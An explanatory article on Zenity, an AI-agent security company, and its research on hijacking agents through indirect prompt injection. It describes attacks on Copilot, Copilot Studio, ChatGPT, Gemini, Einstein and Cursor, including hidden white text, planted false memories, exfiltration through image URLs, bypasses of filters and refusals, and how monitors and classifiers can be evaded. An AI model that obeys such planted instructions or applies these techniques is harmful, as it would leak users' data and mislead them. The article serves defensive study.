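# Zenity: the company and its research on hijacking AI agents

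## The company, its product and the problem it works on

Zenity is an Israeli cybersecurity company that sells software that monitors and restricts the AI agents its customers use. Ben Kliger, its chief executive, and Michael Bargury, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2021. Its engineers work in Tel Aviv, and it runs sales and operations from New York. Outside its own market, it is best known for Zenity Labs, a research team that has shown how an outsider can make agents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others act against the people who use them. In *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, Otto (2026) reported that F5, a Seattle company that secures the traffic to and from other firms' applications, announced the purchase on 3 December 2026. Regulators still have to approve the deal, which F5 expects to close in its second fiscal quarter of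 2027.

### How an attacker takes over an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and data so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. For example, an office assistant might be able to read an employee's mailbox and shared files and send email. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the agent fetches them and writes one. One of those messages might come from a stranger and tell the agent to find a certain contract and email a copy to an outside address. The agent may follow that instruction, whereas a human secretary would recognize it as part of the message and not an order from the boss.

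AI agents can be hijacked because the model receives instructions and outside content together. Before each reply, the program around the model combines the owner's standing instructions, the employee's request and whatever the agent has just retrieved into a single text. Conventional software can keep commands and data in separate channels, but a language model has to infer from wording and position which sentences are instructions and which are material to work on. Developers train models to give the owner's instructions more weight, and they put labels around outside content. Both measures make hijacking less likely but don't rule it out.

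Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for an attack in which someone places instructions in content that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a document, and the agent follows them. If the instructions make the agent pursue the attacker's aim with the access its owner gave it, the result is agent hijacking.

Bargury broke a hijack into three parts in *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, the slides of his August 2024 talk at Black Hat, a large security conference:

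- **A way in.** The attacker's text has to reach the model. In the example the mailbox is the way in, since it accepts messages from anyone.
- **Control of the instructions.** The text has to make the model drop the task in hand and take up the attacker's. Bargury calls this part the jailbreak.
- **A way out, or some other effect.** The agent needs a tool or an output through which data can leave or something can change. Here it is the permission to send mail.

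Bargury compares the three together to remote code execution, a flaw that lets an outsider run programs on someone else's computer. The comparison fits an agent with broad access much better than one that can only write summaries. If the assistant isn't allowed to email outsiders, the stranger's message may still misdirect it, but the contract won't leak unless the attacker finds another way to get it out.

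The employee in the example never clicked on a bad link or opened an attachment. Researchers call such an attack zero-click because the victim doesn't have to click on anything malicious. Some zero-click attacks still need the victim to make an ordinary request of the agent. The attack in Bargury's slides depends on a request the attacker can guess, such as asking for a summary of one's email. Other agents start work automatically whenever a message arrives, so the victim doesn't have to do anything for the attack to work.

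Defenders have two tools, prompt-injection classifiers and hard boundaries. A classifier is a filter meant to catch malicious instructions before the agent reads them, but an attacker can get past it with wording it doesn't recognise. A hard boundary is a limit that ordinary software enforces whatever the model decides. If the mail server refuses every message from the assistant to an outside address, no wording will get the contract out by mail. However, the employee then cannot use the assistant to write to clients, which is why companies are reluctant to rely on hard boundaries alone.

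### From low-code software to agents

Kliger and Bargury are veterans of Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, and met in Microsoft's cloud security division. In an interview for Pulse 2.0's *Zenity*, Kliger recalled that many Microsoft employees were building their own apps and automations without the IT department's knowledge. They used low-code platforms such as Microsoft Power Platform, which let staff build applications with little or no programming. Many of these tools were poorly configured and had access to sensitive internal data.

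Zenity began as a product for finding and repairing such apps. Its first large funding announcement, Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $16.5 Million Series A to Enhance Low-Code/No-Code Security* (2023), lists data leaks, unintended sharing and misuse of identities as the typical faults. Two months later, in November 2023, the company announced support for copilots, the AI assistants that software makers were adding to office programs. It later added support for agents.

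Kliger told M12, Microsoft's venture fund, in its *Founders Feature* (2025) that this "was not a pivot, but a natural progression". That is fair for part of the product. The same office workers build agents with much the same tools and connect them to the same data, so a scanner that finds over-privileged apps can find over-privileged agents. The description fits hijacking less well. An ordinary automation runs the steps its author set, whatever text passes through it, but text can make an agent change course, and a company has to watch the agent while it runs to catch that.

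Zenity's own timeline gives the funding as follows.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Seed | $5 million | Vertex Ventures and UpWest |
| September 2023 | Series A | $16.5 million | Intel Capital |
| July 2024 | Strategic investment | No figure given | M12 (Microsoft) |
| October 2024 | Series B | $38 million | Third Point Ventures and DTCP |
| August 2026 | Series C | $125 million | Norwest |

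Zenity has raised about $185 million in total. Around $10 million of the last round went to founders and employees who sold shares, according to Calcalist's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C as AI agent security startup accelerates global expansion*. The company had 52 employees in October 2024, according to Calcalist's *Zenity raises $38 million Series B to protect AI copilots from cyber threats*. By August 2026 it had more than 230, about 150 of them in Israel.

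Kliger told Calcalist that Zenity takes in "tens of millions of dollars" a year, that revenue tripled in each of the past two years and that it was on course to triple again. He would not give a valuation or discuss profitability when Gordon (2026) interviewed him for *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round to police AI agents*. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) later put the valuation in the August round at $500 million. Neither Globes nor Otto gives a figure for profit.

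Globes also reports a higher sale price than Otto does, $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. The two figures may describe the same deal. EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026) reports that the lower figure is on a cash-free, debt-free basis, with additional equity to retain employees. On such terms the buyer normally pays extra for any cash the company still holds, and Zenity had raised $125 million only four months earlier.

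Most customers are very large companies in finance, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, technology, energy and manufacturing, and nearly all are anonymous. The Series C announcement, Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million to Secure the Era of 1 Billion AI Agents* (2026), names one customer, the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank Corp., and quotes its security chief praising the product. SoftBank Vision Fund 2, part of the same group, invested in that round, so the endorsement is weaker evidence than one from a customer with no stake in Zenity.

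Microsoft is in an even odder position because its products are among the main targets of Zenity's research, yet it employed both founders, owns part of Zenity through its fund, M12, and works with Zenity on sales to their shared customers. The dates suggest that the investment didn't soften the findings, at least at the start. M12 invested in July 2024, and in August Bargury demonstrated a takeover of Microsoft 365 Copilot at Black Hat.

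### What the product does

The software first finds a company's agents by connecting to the services where staff build and run them, then draws up an inventory. SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding to build the security layer* (2026) reports that the software maps each agent's links to other systems and works out its business purpose. The number of agents makes this harder. Kliger told Pulse 2.0 that the largest deployment, at an unnamed technology company, covered more than a million agents, apps and automations.

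Zenity's software next checks the agent's settings. According to the company's *Platform* page, it reviews an agent's configuration, permissions, available tools and use of memory before the agent goes into use. In the office assistant example, this check could show a security team that the agent can read every contract and also write to strangers. The check does not depend on recognising an attack, and it removes ways in and out before anyone tries to use them. Kliger says the scan found 90,000 vulnerabilities at the technology company, which dealt with 80,000 of them within three months.

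Zenity monitors the agent while it runs. Zenity's *AI Detection & Response*, the manual for this part of the product, divides an agent's work into steps: the user's message, each retrieval of data, each use of a tool, each reply, and each request one agent passes to another. This monitoring requires no software on employees' computers. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the customer's administrator gives Zenity permission to read the assistant's transcripts and audit logs through Microsoft's interfaces. Zenity keeps a record of the steps for three months and analyses the contents of messages without storing them.

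Two kinds of check run on this material. Fixed rules look for known patterns or breaches of the customer's policy, such as a message to a domain that isn't on the approved list. Checks based on a language model look for what fixed rules miss, such as a paraphrased attack or a mismatch between the user's request and the agent's actions.

These checks can come too late to prevent harm. According to the manual, the data arrives "within minutes", and the model-based checks run asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for their results. The hijacked office assistant can mail the contract in seconds. An alarm a few minutes later would come after the document has gone, though it would still help the security team contain the damage and find other victims.

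Zenity can block an agent's action only if its software sits in the agent's path. Companies that write their own agents can arrange this by sending each prompt, retrieval and tool call to Zenity's engine, which returns a decision to allow or deny it. Zenity now also sells an enforcement engine called Boundaries, which covers a wider range of platforms. According to Zenity's *The Runtime Boundary for Autonomous AI*, Boundaries checks every action against the customer's rules, then allows it, blocks it or shuts down the agent. The platform can also modify an action, according to the Series C announcement. One financial firm uses Boundaries to stop any message that names a certain confidential project. The firm also requires every agent to have an active human owner in its staff directory. An asset manager bars all its agents from calling certain outside domains.

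About a third of the ready-made rules check a sequence of steps. An agent triggers such a rule if it opens a sensitive file and three steps later tries to send something out, even though neither step looks wrong by itself. The stolen contract fits this pattern, but so does an employee's request that the assistant send a contract to the client, so the rule needs tuning. In *Why Every AI Agent Needs a Runtime Boundary*, an article on Zenity's site, Wise advises customers to run each new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and to turn on enforcement after they have reviewed the results.

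### What "deviating from intent" means

Kliger told Gordon that Zenity looks at what agents do behind the scenes to determine "if they're deviating from their intent". Zenity's *Beyond Authorization* compares what a user asked for with the objective that the agent's actions, taken together, appear to serve. If someone asks for a summary of third-quarter revenue and the agent starts calling up payroll records, the two no longer match. A second comparison checks the agent's behaviour against a one-sentence statement of its job, such as processing refund requests. The approach is appealing because checking permissions would not reveal these differences, since the same rights to read customer records and send email allow an agent to prepare an analyst's report or to steal data.

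Software has to infer intent in this sense, and it can get it wrong. Zenity trains small models for this on examples of attacks and on harmless inputs that resemble attacks. It also feeds text through a small language model and checks the model's internal activations for signs of manipulation. One detector is tuned to miss few attacks, and another model sorts its alerts. A second detector is tuned to raise few false alarms and does the live blocking. *Beyond Authorization* acknowledges that agents often have good reason to touch systems the user did not mention, and that it is hard to decide how large a departure from the user's request should count as meaningful.

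This fits poorly with the company's advertising. In its Series C announcement, Zenity says it "deterministically" allows, modifies or blocks an action "by understanding an agent's intent", but its manual describes the model-based checks as having "probabilistic outcomes". Both can be true only if "deterministically" refers to how a verdict is enforced, not how it is reached. Ordinary code can apply a check's verdict without exception, but the verdict may still be wrong. The ban on certain domains is a hard boundary in the full sense because it does not depend on a model's output, whereas an attacker who can mislead a classifier can get past a block that relies on its reading of intent.

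It is hard to say how often that happens, because neither the manual nor *Beyond Authorization* gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and the funding announcements and the reports of the sale cite no independent test of either. Zenity reports that one unnamed technology company fixed 90% of its existing vulnerabilities within four months with two full-time staff, and that an unnamed consulting firm cut security violations by 90%. The first figure measures repairs to bad settings, and the second depends on what the firm counts as a violation. Neither measures how many hijackings the software catches or how often it stops legitimate work.

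In April 2026 the research firm Gartner called Zenity the "Company to Beat" in AI agent governance, a phrase the company often quotes. According to Zenity, Gartner weighs technical capabilities, customer implementations, partnerships and influence in the field. The rating is an opinion of Zenity's market standing, and Gartner states that its publications "should not be construed as statements of fact".

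### The limits of an outside vendor

Zenity does not run the platforms it monitors. Microsoft decides what appears in Copilot's logs and whether an outside product may interrupt an action, and OpenAI decides the same for ChatGPT. Zenity cannot see or stop anything that a platform's owner leaves out of its interfaces. Kunal Anand, chief product officer of Zenity's buyer, F5, made the same point in a post that Otto quotes: "Zenity alone can enforce to the extent of its integrations." Anand was explaining why Zenity needs F5, so he had good reason to stress the gap, but the manual's dependence on logs and permissions supports his point.

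Part of Zenity's answer has been to build its controls into the agent platforms. Enterprise Security Tech describes an integration with Microsoft Foundry, a service for building agents, that applies Zenity's rules to every action as it executes and can stop it. This requires the platform owner's cooperation, so Zenity depends on companies whose flaws it publishes. The sale to F5 offers another route. F5's equipment handles traffic between agents and the applications and models they call, so it can block a request without the platform's help, while Zenity supplies the knowledge of what the agent should be doing. The combination should help most with agents that companies host themselves, because an assistant that reads mail and files within Microsoft's cloud may never send that traffic through F5's equipment.

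### Zenity Labs

The research arm has more than 30 threat researchers. It helps lead work on a list of the top ten risks in agent software for OWASP, a security body whose lists many companies use as checklists. In March 2025 it held the first AI Agent Security Summit, a conference for researchers and security staff. In August 2026 it launched AI Total, a scanner for skills, after finding dozens of malicious ones that had evaded detection. Skills are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. The research arm is known for its attacks on Microsoft's copilots, on ChatGPT and other assistants (a set it named AgentFlayer), and on AI browsers (which it named PleaseFix).

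Zenity has a commercial interest in all of these findings. "That research directly feeds back into our product," Kliger told Calcalist, and the company's Series C announcement to customers and investors lists the attacks among its achievements. The product is easier to sell when agents look more dangerous, so Zenity has a motive to choose the most alarming demonstrations and names, and to say less about attempts that failed. Inventing results would be harder, because a vendor can rerun a reported attack on its own product and dispute it. A vendor's fix is good evidence that the flaw was real, but little evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a company with ordinary defences. Zenity's claims about how often attacks succeed warrant the same caution as any seller's claims.

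## Attacks on Microsoft's Copilots, 2022 to 2025

Zenity's early research was on automation and app-building tools, not AI. In March 2022 the company found a flaw in Code by Zapier, a service that runs customers' own code as part of their automations. According to Zenity's *ZAPESCAPE*, any user on a company's account could take over the environment that ran the account's code, including the administrator's, and steal data or falsify results. By August 2022, Zapier had adopted Zenity's proposed fix, a separate environment for each user. At Black Hat the next year, Bargury's *All You Need Is Guest* (2023) showed how a guest account could be used to steal data through Microsoft Power Platform. Companies give outsiders guest accounts to share selected files, and a guest is supposed to see nothing else. Bargury used one to find database credentials in Power Apps, the platform's app builder, and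 then copied the databases' contents. The attack required only a guest account and a trial licence, Techzine's *Guest accounts Microsoft 365 lead to major cyber threat* (2023) reported. Bargury said he was working with Microsoft on fixes.

### The 2024 talks

One of Bargury's two talks at Black Hat in August 2024 covered Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code service for building chatbots and agents. Many of its bots were open to the public without a login, according to Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024). An employee could also build their own identity into a bot, and a stranger who found the bot could then use that employee's access. Bargury's team searched the web for open bots and found tens of thousands. He said Microsoft had since fixed the faults and let administrators forbid public sharing. PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft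 Copilot chatbot is easy* pointed out that the new defaults did not protect bots companies had already built.

The other talk was about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers an employee's questions from their mail, files and Teams chats. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists six demonstrations. In three of them the attacker had already taken over an employee's account, and in the other three the attacker started from outside the company.

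Someone with a stolen account can read the victim's mail without AI, but Copilot made the next steps quicker. In one demonstration, Zenity's tool LOLCopilot identified the people the victim worked with most, found the latest exchange with each and had Copilot draft a phishing message in the victim's style. In another, the attacker used Copilot to read protected documents without leaving a trace. Zenity released LOLCopilot so that companies' own security testers could try such attacks on their employers. In TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections*, Bargury said his team had made the tool "explicitly very slow" to use, which makes large-scale misuse harder.

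The attacks from outside needed only an email. In the bank fraud demonstration, the attacker emails someone at the company false bank details for a supplier and hides instructions in the email's code. The victim doesn't have to open the email, because Copilot searches the mailbox. When the victim later asks Copilot for the supplier's bank details, it retrieves the email, follows the hidden instructions and gives the attacker's account number.

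Copilot also cites a genuine company file as its source. This is possible because, as Bargury explains in his Black Hat slides, search results reach the model as more text in its prompt, so a planted email can control the reference as well as the answer. An employee who glances at the reference sees a document they trust. The victim has to ask a question that the attacker anticipated, but someone in accounts will eventually ask for a supplier's bank details.

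Another email made Copilot direct its user to a fake Microsoft login page. The demonstration of data theft was less impressive. Hidden instructions had Copilot search the company's files for the answer to one yes-or-no question about earnings, then show the user one of two links based on the answer. A click would have revealed only that answer, and, as Willison noted in his *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, the attacker still had to trick the user into clicking.

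Bargury called the outside attacks "remote copilot execution", after remote code execution. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) explained that Copilot carries out operations on the user's behalf, although it runs no programs for the attacker. Whoever controls its instructions can therefore do whatever Copilot can do for that user. In August 2024, Copilot's abilities were fairly limited. According to the slides, it reached the web only through Bing, Microsoft restricted links and images in its answers, and users had to choose which plugins to turn on. The false bank details cause a loss only if an employee makes the payment.

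*Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Microsoft said it appreciated the research and was working with Bargury on the problems. Microsoft also played the attacks down, saying in a statement to The Register, quoted by PC Gamer, that the methods "require prior compromise of a system or social engineering". That description is accurate for the phishing from a stolen account, but it fits the bank fraud poorly, because the victim only asks the company's own assistant a routine question.

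Bargury credited Microsoft for its effort and told Schwartz that his team had found ten security mechanisms inside Copilot. He also wanted a filter that would catch hidden instructions the way spam filters catch junk email. Microsoft had by then announced Prompt Shields, a prompt-injection classifier for developers, and it probably also used a filter of this kind to respond to Zenity's next attack.

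### The customer-service agent

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Without any employee taking part, the agent watched an inbox for clients' requests, looked up each client's past work with the firm, chose a suitable consultant and forwarded the request with that background. Zenity built a simplified replica of the agent. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* article describes the replica and explains how an attacker explores such an agent.

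| Permission | Normal use | Use in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on any email sent to the support inbox | Receive customers' requests | Receive the attacker's instructions |
| Read a file of account owners and the customer records in Salesforce | Find the right representative and the customer's history | Collect the data |
| Send email | Forward the request to the representative | Deliver the data to the attacker |

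All three are ordinary for a customer-service agent. Together they let a stranger email the agent, have it fetch data and receive the result, without a login or a stolen password. Each incoming email triggered the agent, so nobody at the company had to prompt it.

The attacker starts with only a support address, which companies publish. Zenity's first email told the agent to send the names of its knowledge sources (the files it consults) to an outside address, and the agent did so. Another email produced a list of its tools, including an internal Copilot Studio search tool that Zenity had not added. With this information, the attacker could give precise orders. Zenity Labs' second *AgentFlayer* article reports that a further email returned the whole file of account owners, about 10 rows. Another had the agent query Salesforce and send back dozens of customer records, as many as would fit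 in one message.

Zenity describes this as leaking the company's "entire" customer database. However, Mitchell (2025) reports in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that the replica drew on a Salesforce test account, and Zenity doesn't say how many records it held. Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time. At roughly that rate, an attacker would need many emails to copy a large company's database, and each email would give someone another chance to notice the attack.

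Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. Zenity tested the fix the next day and found that the attack no longer worked. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, which reproduces the entry, MITRE classes the case as an exercise and says Zenity built the target.

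### Two common misreadings

Zenity attacked its own replica of the McKinsey agent shown in Microsoft's video, not McKinsey's agent itself, though its publicity gives that impression. In the press release for its August 2025 Black Hat talk, which also covered attacks on other companies' assistants, Zenity (2025) wrote that an agent "showcased by Microsoft on stage" had leaked entire customer databases. The experiment is good evidence of what Copilot Studio allowed at the time, but it doesn't show what a stranger could have taken from McKinsey, which may have set limits that a promotional video wouldn't mention.

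The other misreading concerns Zenity's statement, in the same press release, that it had found more than 3,000 such agents online that could disclose which internal tools they had. Getting an agent to list its tools was an early step in the attack on the replica and did not involve stealing data. Zenity did not report taking customer records from any of the 3,000, and some of them may have no tools worth abusing. But a news summary, *Major AI agents found vulnerable to hijacking, study finds*, reported that Copilot Studio had "leaked CRM databases from over 3,000 agents". (CRM, or customer relationship management, refers to software such as Salesforce.) Mitchell puts the number at 3,500 and describes the agents as wide open to similar attacks, which also goes beyond the press release.

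PC Gamer's article contains an unrelated 3,000. In 2024 Zenity estimated that an average large American company already had that many Copilot Studio bots.

### Filters and permissions

Microsoft did not explain its fix. Zenity concluded from its tests that Microsoft had relied mainly on a prompt-injection classifier, which now recognised the malicious emails. Zenity argues that the classifier blocks known wordings but leaves the weakness in place. The agent still follows instructions in text that strangers send it, and an attacker can rewrite the same instruction in another tone or language, or hide it in text about a harmless subject. Zenity compares the fix to adding a sample to a list of known malware, which does not stop new malware.

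The comparison somewhat understates what classifiers can do, since a trained one can catch wordings it has never seen. Zenity also predicted that someone would find a reworded email that got past the new filter, but its article doesn't include one. The company had a commercial interest as well, since Zenity (2025) announced its own protection for Copilot Studio agents in September 2025. Its argument applies equally to the model-based checks in that product. Even so, the argument is sound for an inbox open to everyone, because an attacker can keep sending new versions with almost no effort and needs only one to get through.

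Zapier's fix in 2022 was much stronger. It gave each user a separate environment that other users' code could not reach, whatever that code contained. Tighter permissions would have set similar hard limits on the customer-service agent.

Zenity advises builders to list the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. Such a list would have blocked the stranger's emails, but in a support inbox it would also block emails from new customers. An attacker who had broken into a listed customer's mailbox could still trigger the agent.

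It would have been easier to block the agent from sending mail to outside addresses, which it had no need to do because its job was to forward requests to colleagues. A hijacked agent could then have done little worse than mislead a colleague. Builders could also have restricted the Salesforce tool to the account of the customer who had written in, which would have kept other customers' records out of reach.

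Microsoft now gives similar advice. *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) lists agents that can email data out of the company among ten common configuration mistakes. The danger is greatest when the model chooses the recipient and content as it works. Microsoft tells administrators to set policies on the email connector (the agent's link to a mail service), switch off actions the agent doesn't need and require human approval for risky ones. It also recommends filters that check for injections while the agent runs. Customers have to do most of this work, although in 2025 Microsoft treated the hijack as a critical flaw in its own platform and paid for the report.

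### Hype, and what other firms found

*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* appeared on Office 365 IT Pros, Tony Redmond's site about Microsoft's office software. The article expresses an instinctive suspicion of reports from companies that sell the remedy, because so many are "overhyped text" meant to enhance the company's credentials. It takes this one seriously because Microsoft's security response team did. That is a sensible test, since Microsoft had no reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. The article says it would be an overreaction to stop employees building agents, and suggests letting a limited group build them, with a review before publication.

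Later findings by other firms mostly support Zenity's argument. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025), by the security company Tenable, describes an attack on a travel-booking agent that Tenable had built itself. A simple prompt injection made the agent reveal several customers' records, including credit card details, and cut the price of a trip to $0. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* reported that the customers were invented and the agent's permissions were too broad. Like Zenity's replica, it was a test of what the platform permits.

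A flaw made public in January 2026 is a closer match. According to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, the attacker typed instructions into a SharePoint form that a Copilot Studio agent read, and the agent sent data out by email. ThreatCluster's *Microsoft and Salesforce Address AI Agent Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities* (2026) credits the discovery to Capsule Security and reports that Microsoft patched the flaw. Microsoft's entry in MITRE's public register of software flaws, *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), confirms that an attacker with no account could view sensitive information. The flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

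Nine months after Microsoft's fix, text from outsiders could still make an agent email them data. Zenity had correctly predicted that another injection would turn up. This doesn't prove that rewording alone gets an injection past the classifier, because the classifier may have treated text from a form differently from text in an email. Adversa AI also reports that defences detected the data leaving but didn't block it. If so, a better classifier would not have helped much, because the defences lacked a way to stop the email.

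Microsoft reports that several earlier attacks on Copilot no longer work and that it keeps updating its protections. This is consistent with Zenity's argument, under which each fix would stop one attack until someone found another. But outsiders would see much the same thing if the defences were steadily improving, and too few flaws have been published to show whether new attacks are getting harder to find.

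## The Black Hat 2025 attacks on ChatGPT and other assistants

Bargury returned to Black Hat on 6 August 2025 with Tamir Ishay Sharbat, a threat researcher at Zenity. Under the name AgentFlayer, they presented attacks on six products: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Studio (the customer-service replica), Salesforce's assistant Einstein, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports that Bargury began with the last slide of his 2024 talk and asked whether anything was better. He said the assistants had changed but not improved. They could now do more on a user's behalf and reach more company data, so a hijacker could do more damage.

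### A document uploaded to ChatGPT

OpenAI had recently added Connectors, which let ChatGPT search a user's files in services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. Zenity Labs published a step-by-step account of an attack that used the Google Drive connector to steal API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to online services.

The attacker hid instructions in a document in tiny white type, which a person would overlook but ChatGPT reads along with everything else. The attack began when the victim uploaded the file and asked for a summary. People often do this with files from outside their organization, and a dishonest employee could make it more likely that someone uploads a file with the hidden instructions by planting them in many internal documents.

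The hidden text instructed ChatGPT to skip the summary, search the victim's Drive for API keys and not mention the search. Because models tend to refuse requests for sensitive data, the attacker wrote the instructions as a plea from someone facing a deadline.

The attack on ChatGPT used an image to send out stolen data. To show an image, ChatGPT writes its web address into the reply, and the user's browser immediately requests the file from the server at that address. The address can include extra text, which the server receives with the request. If a hijacked ChatGPT adds stolen keys to the address of an image the attacker controls, the browser delivers them to the attacker when it loads the image. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the image can be a single transparent dot.

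OpenAI already knew that data could be stolen this way. ChatGPT checked each image's address before showing the image, and this check blocked Zenity's first attempt, so no data got out. Zenity then put an image on a reputable hosting service that the check accepted. Anyone can rent space on that service and see the incoming requests, so Zenity received the keys.

A few weeks earlier, Bargury had listed this check among the hard boundaries in his essay *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress In Security From AI* (2025). He understood it to pass only addresses that the user had supplied, and warned that it would hold only until someone found a bypass. If that was the rule, the check failed to enforce it, because ChatGPT itself had written the keys into the address. Zenity Labs instead describes a test of whether an address is safe, which is little use when the host is reputable and the stolen data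 is in the text added to the address. The essay reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot was stricter and did not display such images at all, which gives an attacker much less to work with but also means answers without pictures.

Zenity credits this way of sending data out to Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who had used it against ChatGPT in an attack he called SpAIware. Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* describes an even earlier attack by Rehberger, from 2023, that worked in nearly the same way. A Google Doc shared with the user made Google's chatbot copy data from the conversation into an image address. Google allowed images only from its own domain, but outsiders could run programs on part of that domain. Google and OpenAI both trusted a host that strangers could also use. The main difference in 2025 was that Connectors extended the theft from the conversation to the user's files.

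The image could carry only small amounts of data, not whole documents, according to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*. That limit does little to protect API keys, which are short.

### A shared file and false memories

Press reports often conflate the uploaded-document attack with a second demonstration, in which the victim uploads nothing. According to Bargury's summary of the talk, *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), the attacker needs only the target's email address to gain control of ChatGPT "for the current and any future conversation". Zenity's press release calls the attack "email-triggered", which is probably loose wording, since it suggests that an email to the victim sets off the attack. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* explains that the attacker used the address to share a Google Drive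 file containing hidden instructions, and SC Media also reported that the malicious prompts came from Google Drive.

Accounts differ on what the victim does next. SecurityWeek reports that the victim tells ChatGPT to process the attacker's file. The Decoder reports that once the file is in the victim's Drive, a harmless request to summarize a recent meeting could trigger the attack. The second version is much more dangerous because the victim doesn't need to know the file exists, but it works only if ChatGPT's search picks the attacker's file out of everything else in the Drive.

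Once in control, the attacker could steal keys or plant a false memory. ChatGPT's memory is a set of notes about the user that it consults in later conversations, so a planted note continues to affect its answers after the victim closes the original chat. In one of Bargury's videos, a false memory makes ChatGPT recommend a malicious code library to a user who asks for code. In another, ChatGPT persuades the user to do something foolish. The first is more dangerous because a developer who followed the recommendation would install the attacker's software.

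Rehberger had planted memories too. An account quoted in Schneier's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) describes how he got ChatGPT to store false memories that a user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. Files in Google Drive were already one way to plant them. Zenity's demonstration therefore mainly showed that an old weakness was still open a year later, when ChatGPT had become more useful to an attacker.

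The implants didn't always work. Bargury's July essay shows ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, refusing to follow a Drive document's instruction to store a memory. He gives this as an example of training helping somewhat. Neither his summary of the talk nor the press release gives a success rate, so it is hard to tell whether such refusals were typical.

Zenity documented the uploaded-document attack in much more detail than the takeover by email address. It described the document attack step by step, including the attempt that failed. Bargury's summary of the takeover gives the results, videos and the status of the fix, but not the steps. Zenity Labs also published a longer article by Dmitry Lozovoy on zero-click and one-click attacks against ChatGPT two days after the talk.

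Some newspapers claimed more than Bargury did. Ynetnews' *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability* (2025) described a "full account takeover", and TRT World's *Israeli cybersecurity firm reveals 'zero-click' hack targeting ChatGPT* (2025) added that the attacker could access past chats. An account takeover normally means the attacker can log in as the victim. Bargury's summary describes an attacker who steers the victim's own ChatGPT through planted text, and mentions only current and future conversations.

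### Salesforce, Cursor, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Salesforce designed Einstein to resist hijacking. When a sales representative asks for customer records, ordinary code displays them without the model reading them first. But Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* reports that the records stay in the conversation, and that the model reads them when the representative asks a follow-up question.

An attacker could plant instructions by filling in a public support form, which creates a case in the company's Salesforce records. The representative then had to ask Einstein for the open cases, and after that what the first one was about. On the second question, Einstein replaced the customers' email addresses with ones the attacker controlled. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* (2025) adds that each new address contained the original in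 coded form, so the attacker could tell who a message was meant for. The attacker could then read customers' mail and pass it on.

The attack works only if the company has given Einstein permission to change contact details, which is off by default. Zenity calls this likely because an administrator can turn it on with a couple of clicks. Bargury's team found hundreds of suitable forms through web searches, but the forms don't show whether a company uses Einstein or what permissions Einstein has.

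The attack on Cursor went through Jira, a program that companies use to track work and support requests. Some companies automatically turn customer emails into Jira tickets, so a stranger can create a ticket by sending an email. When a developer asked Cursor to look up tickets, a planted ticket made it collect credentials from the developer's computer and send them out. SC Media reports that the demonstration assumed Cursor was running in a mode that doesn't ask for approval at each step. Cursor refused a plain request for API keys, but a reworded one succeeded. At the same conference, Rebecca Lynch of Nvidia demonstrated her own attacks on Cursor, which makes it less likely that Zenity had found an isolated fault.

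Attacks sent by email or calendar invitation also worked on Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and were much the same as those Bargury had used on Copilot in 2024. In the videos, Gemini gives the attacker's bank details as a supplier's, and both assistants direct the user to a phishing link. According to the press release, the attacks also stole sensitive conversations from both assistants, but none of the videos in Bargury's summary shows this.

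### Zero-click and one-click

Bargury calls an attack one-click if the victim has to take one ill-advised action, such as following a link, and zero-click if the victim has "nothing tangible they can do to protect themselves".

| Attack | What the victim does | Zenity's label |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, uploaded document | Uploads the attacker's file and asks about it | Zero-click |
| ChatGPT, shared file | Asks about the file or, by another account, asks an ordinary question | Zero-click |
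| Einstein | Asks for open cases, then about the first | Zero-click |
| Cursor with Jira | Asks Cursor to look up tickets | Zero-click |
| Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks a routine question, then acts on the answer | One-click |

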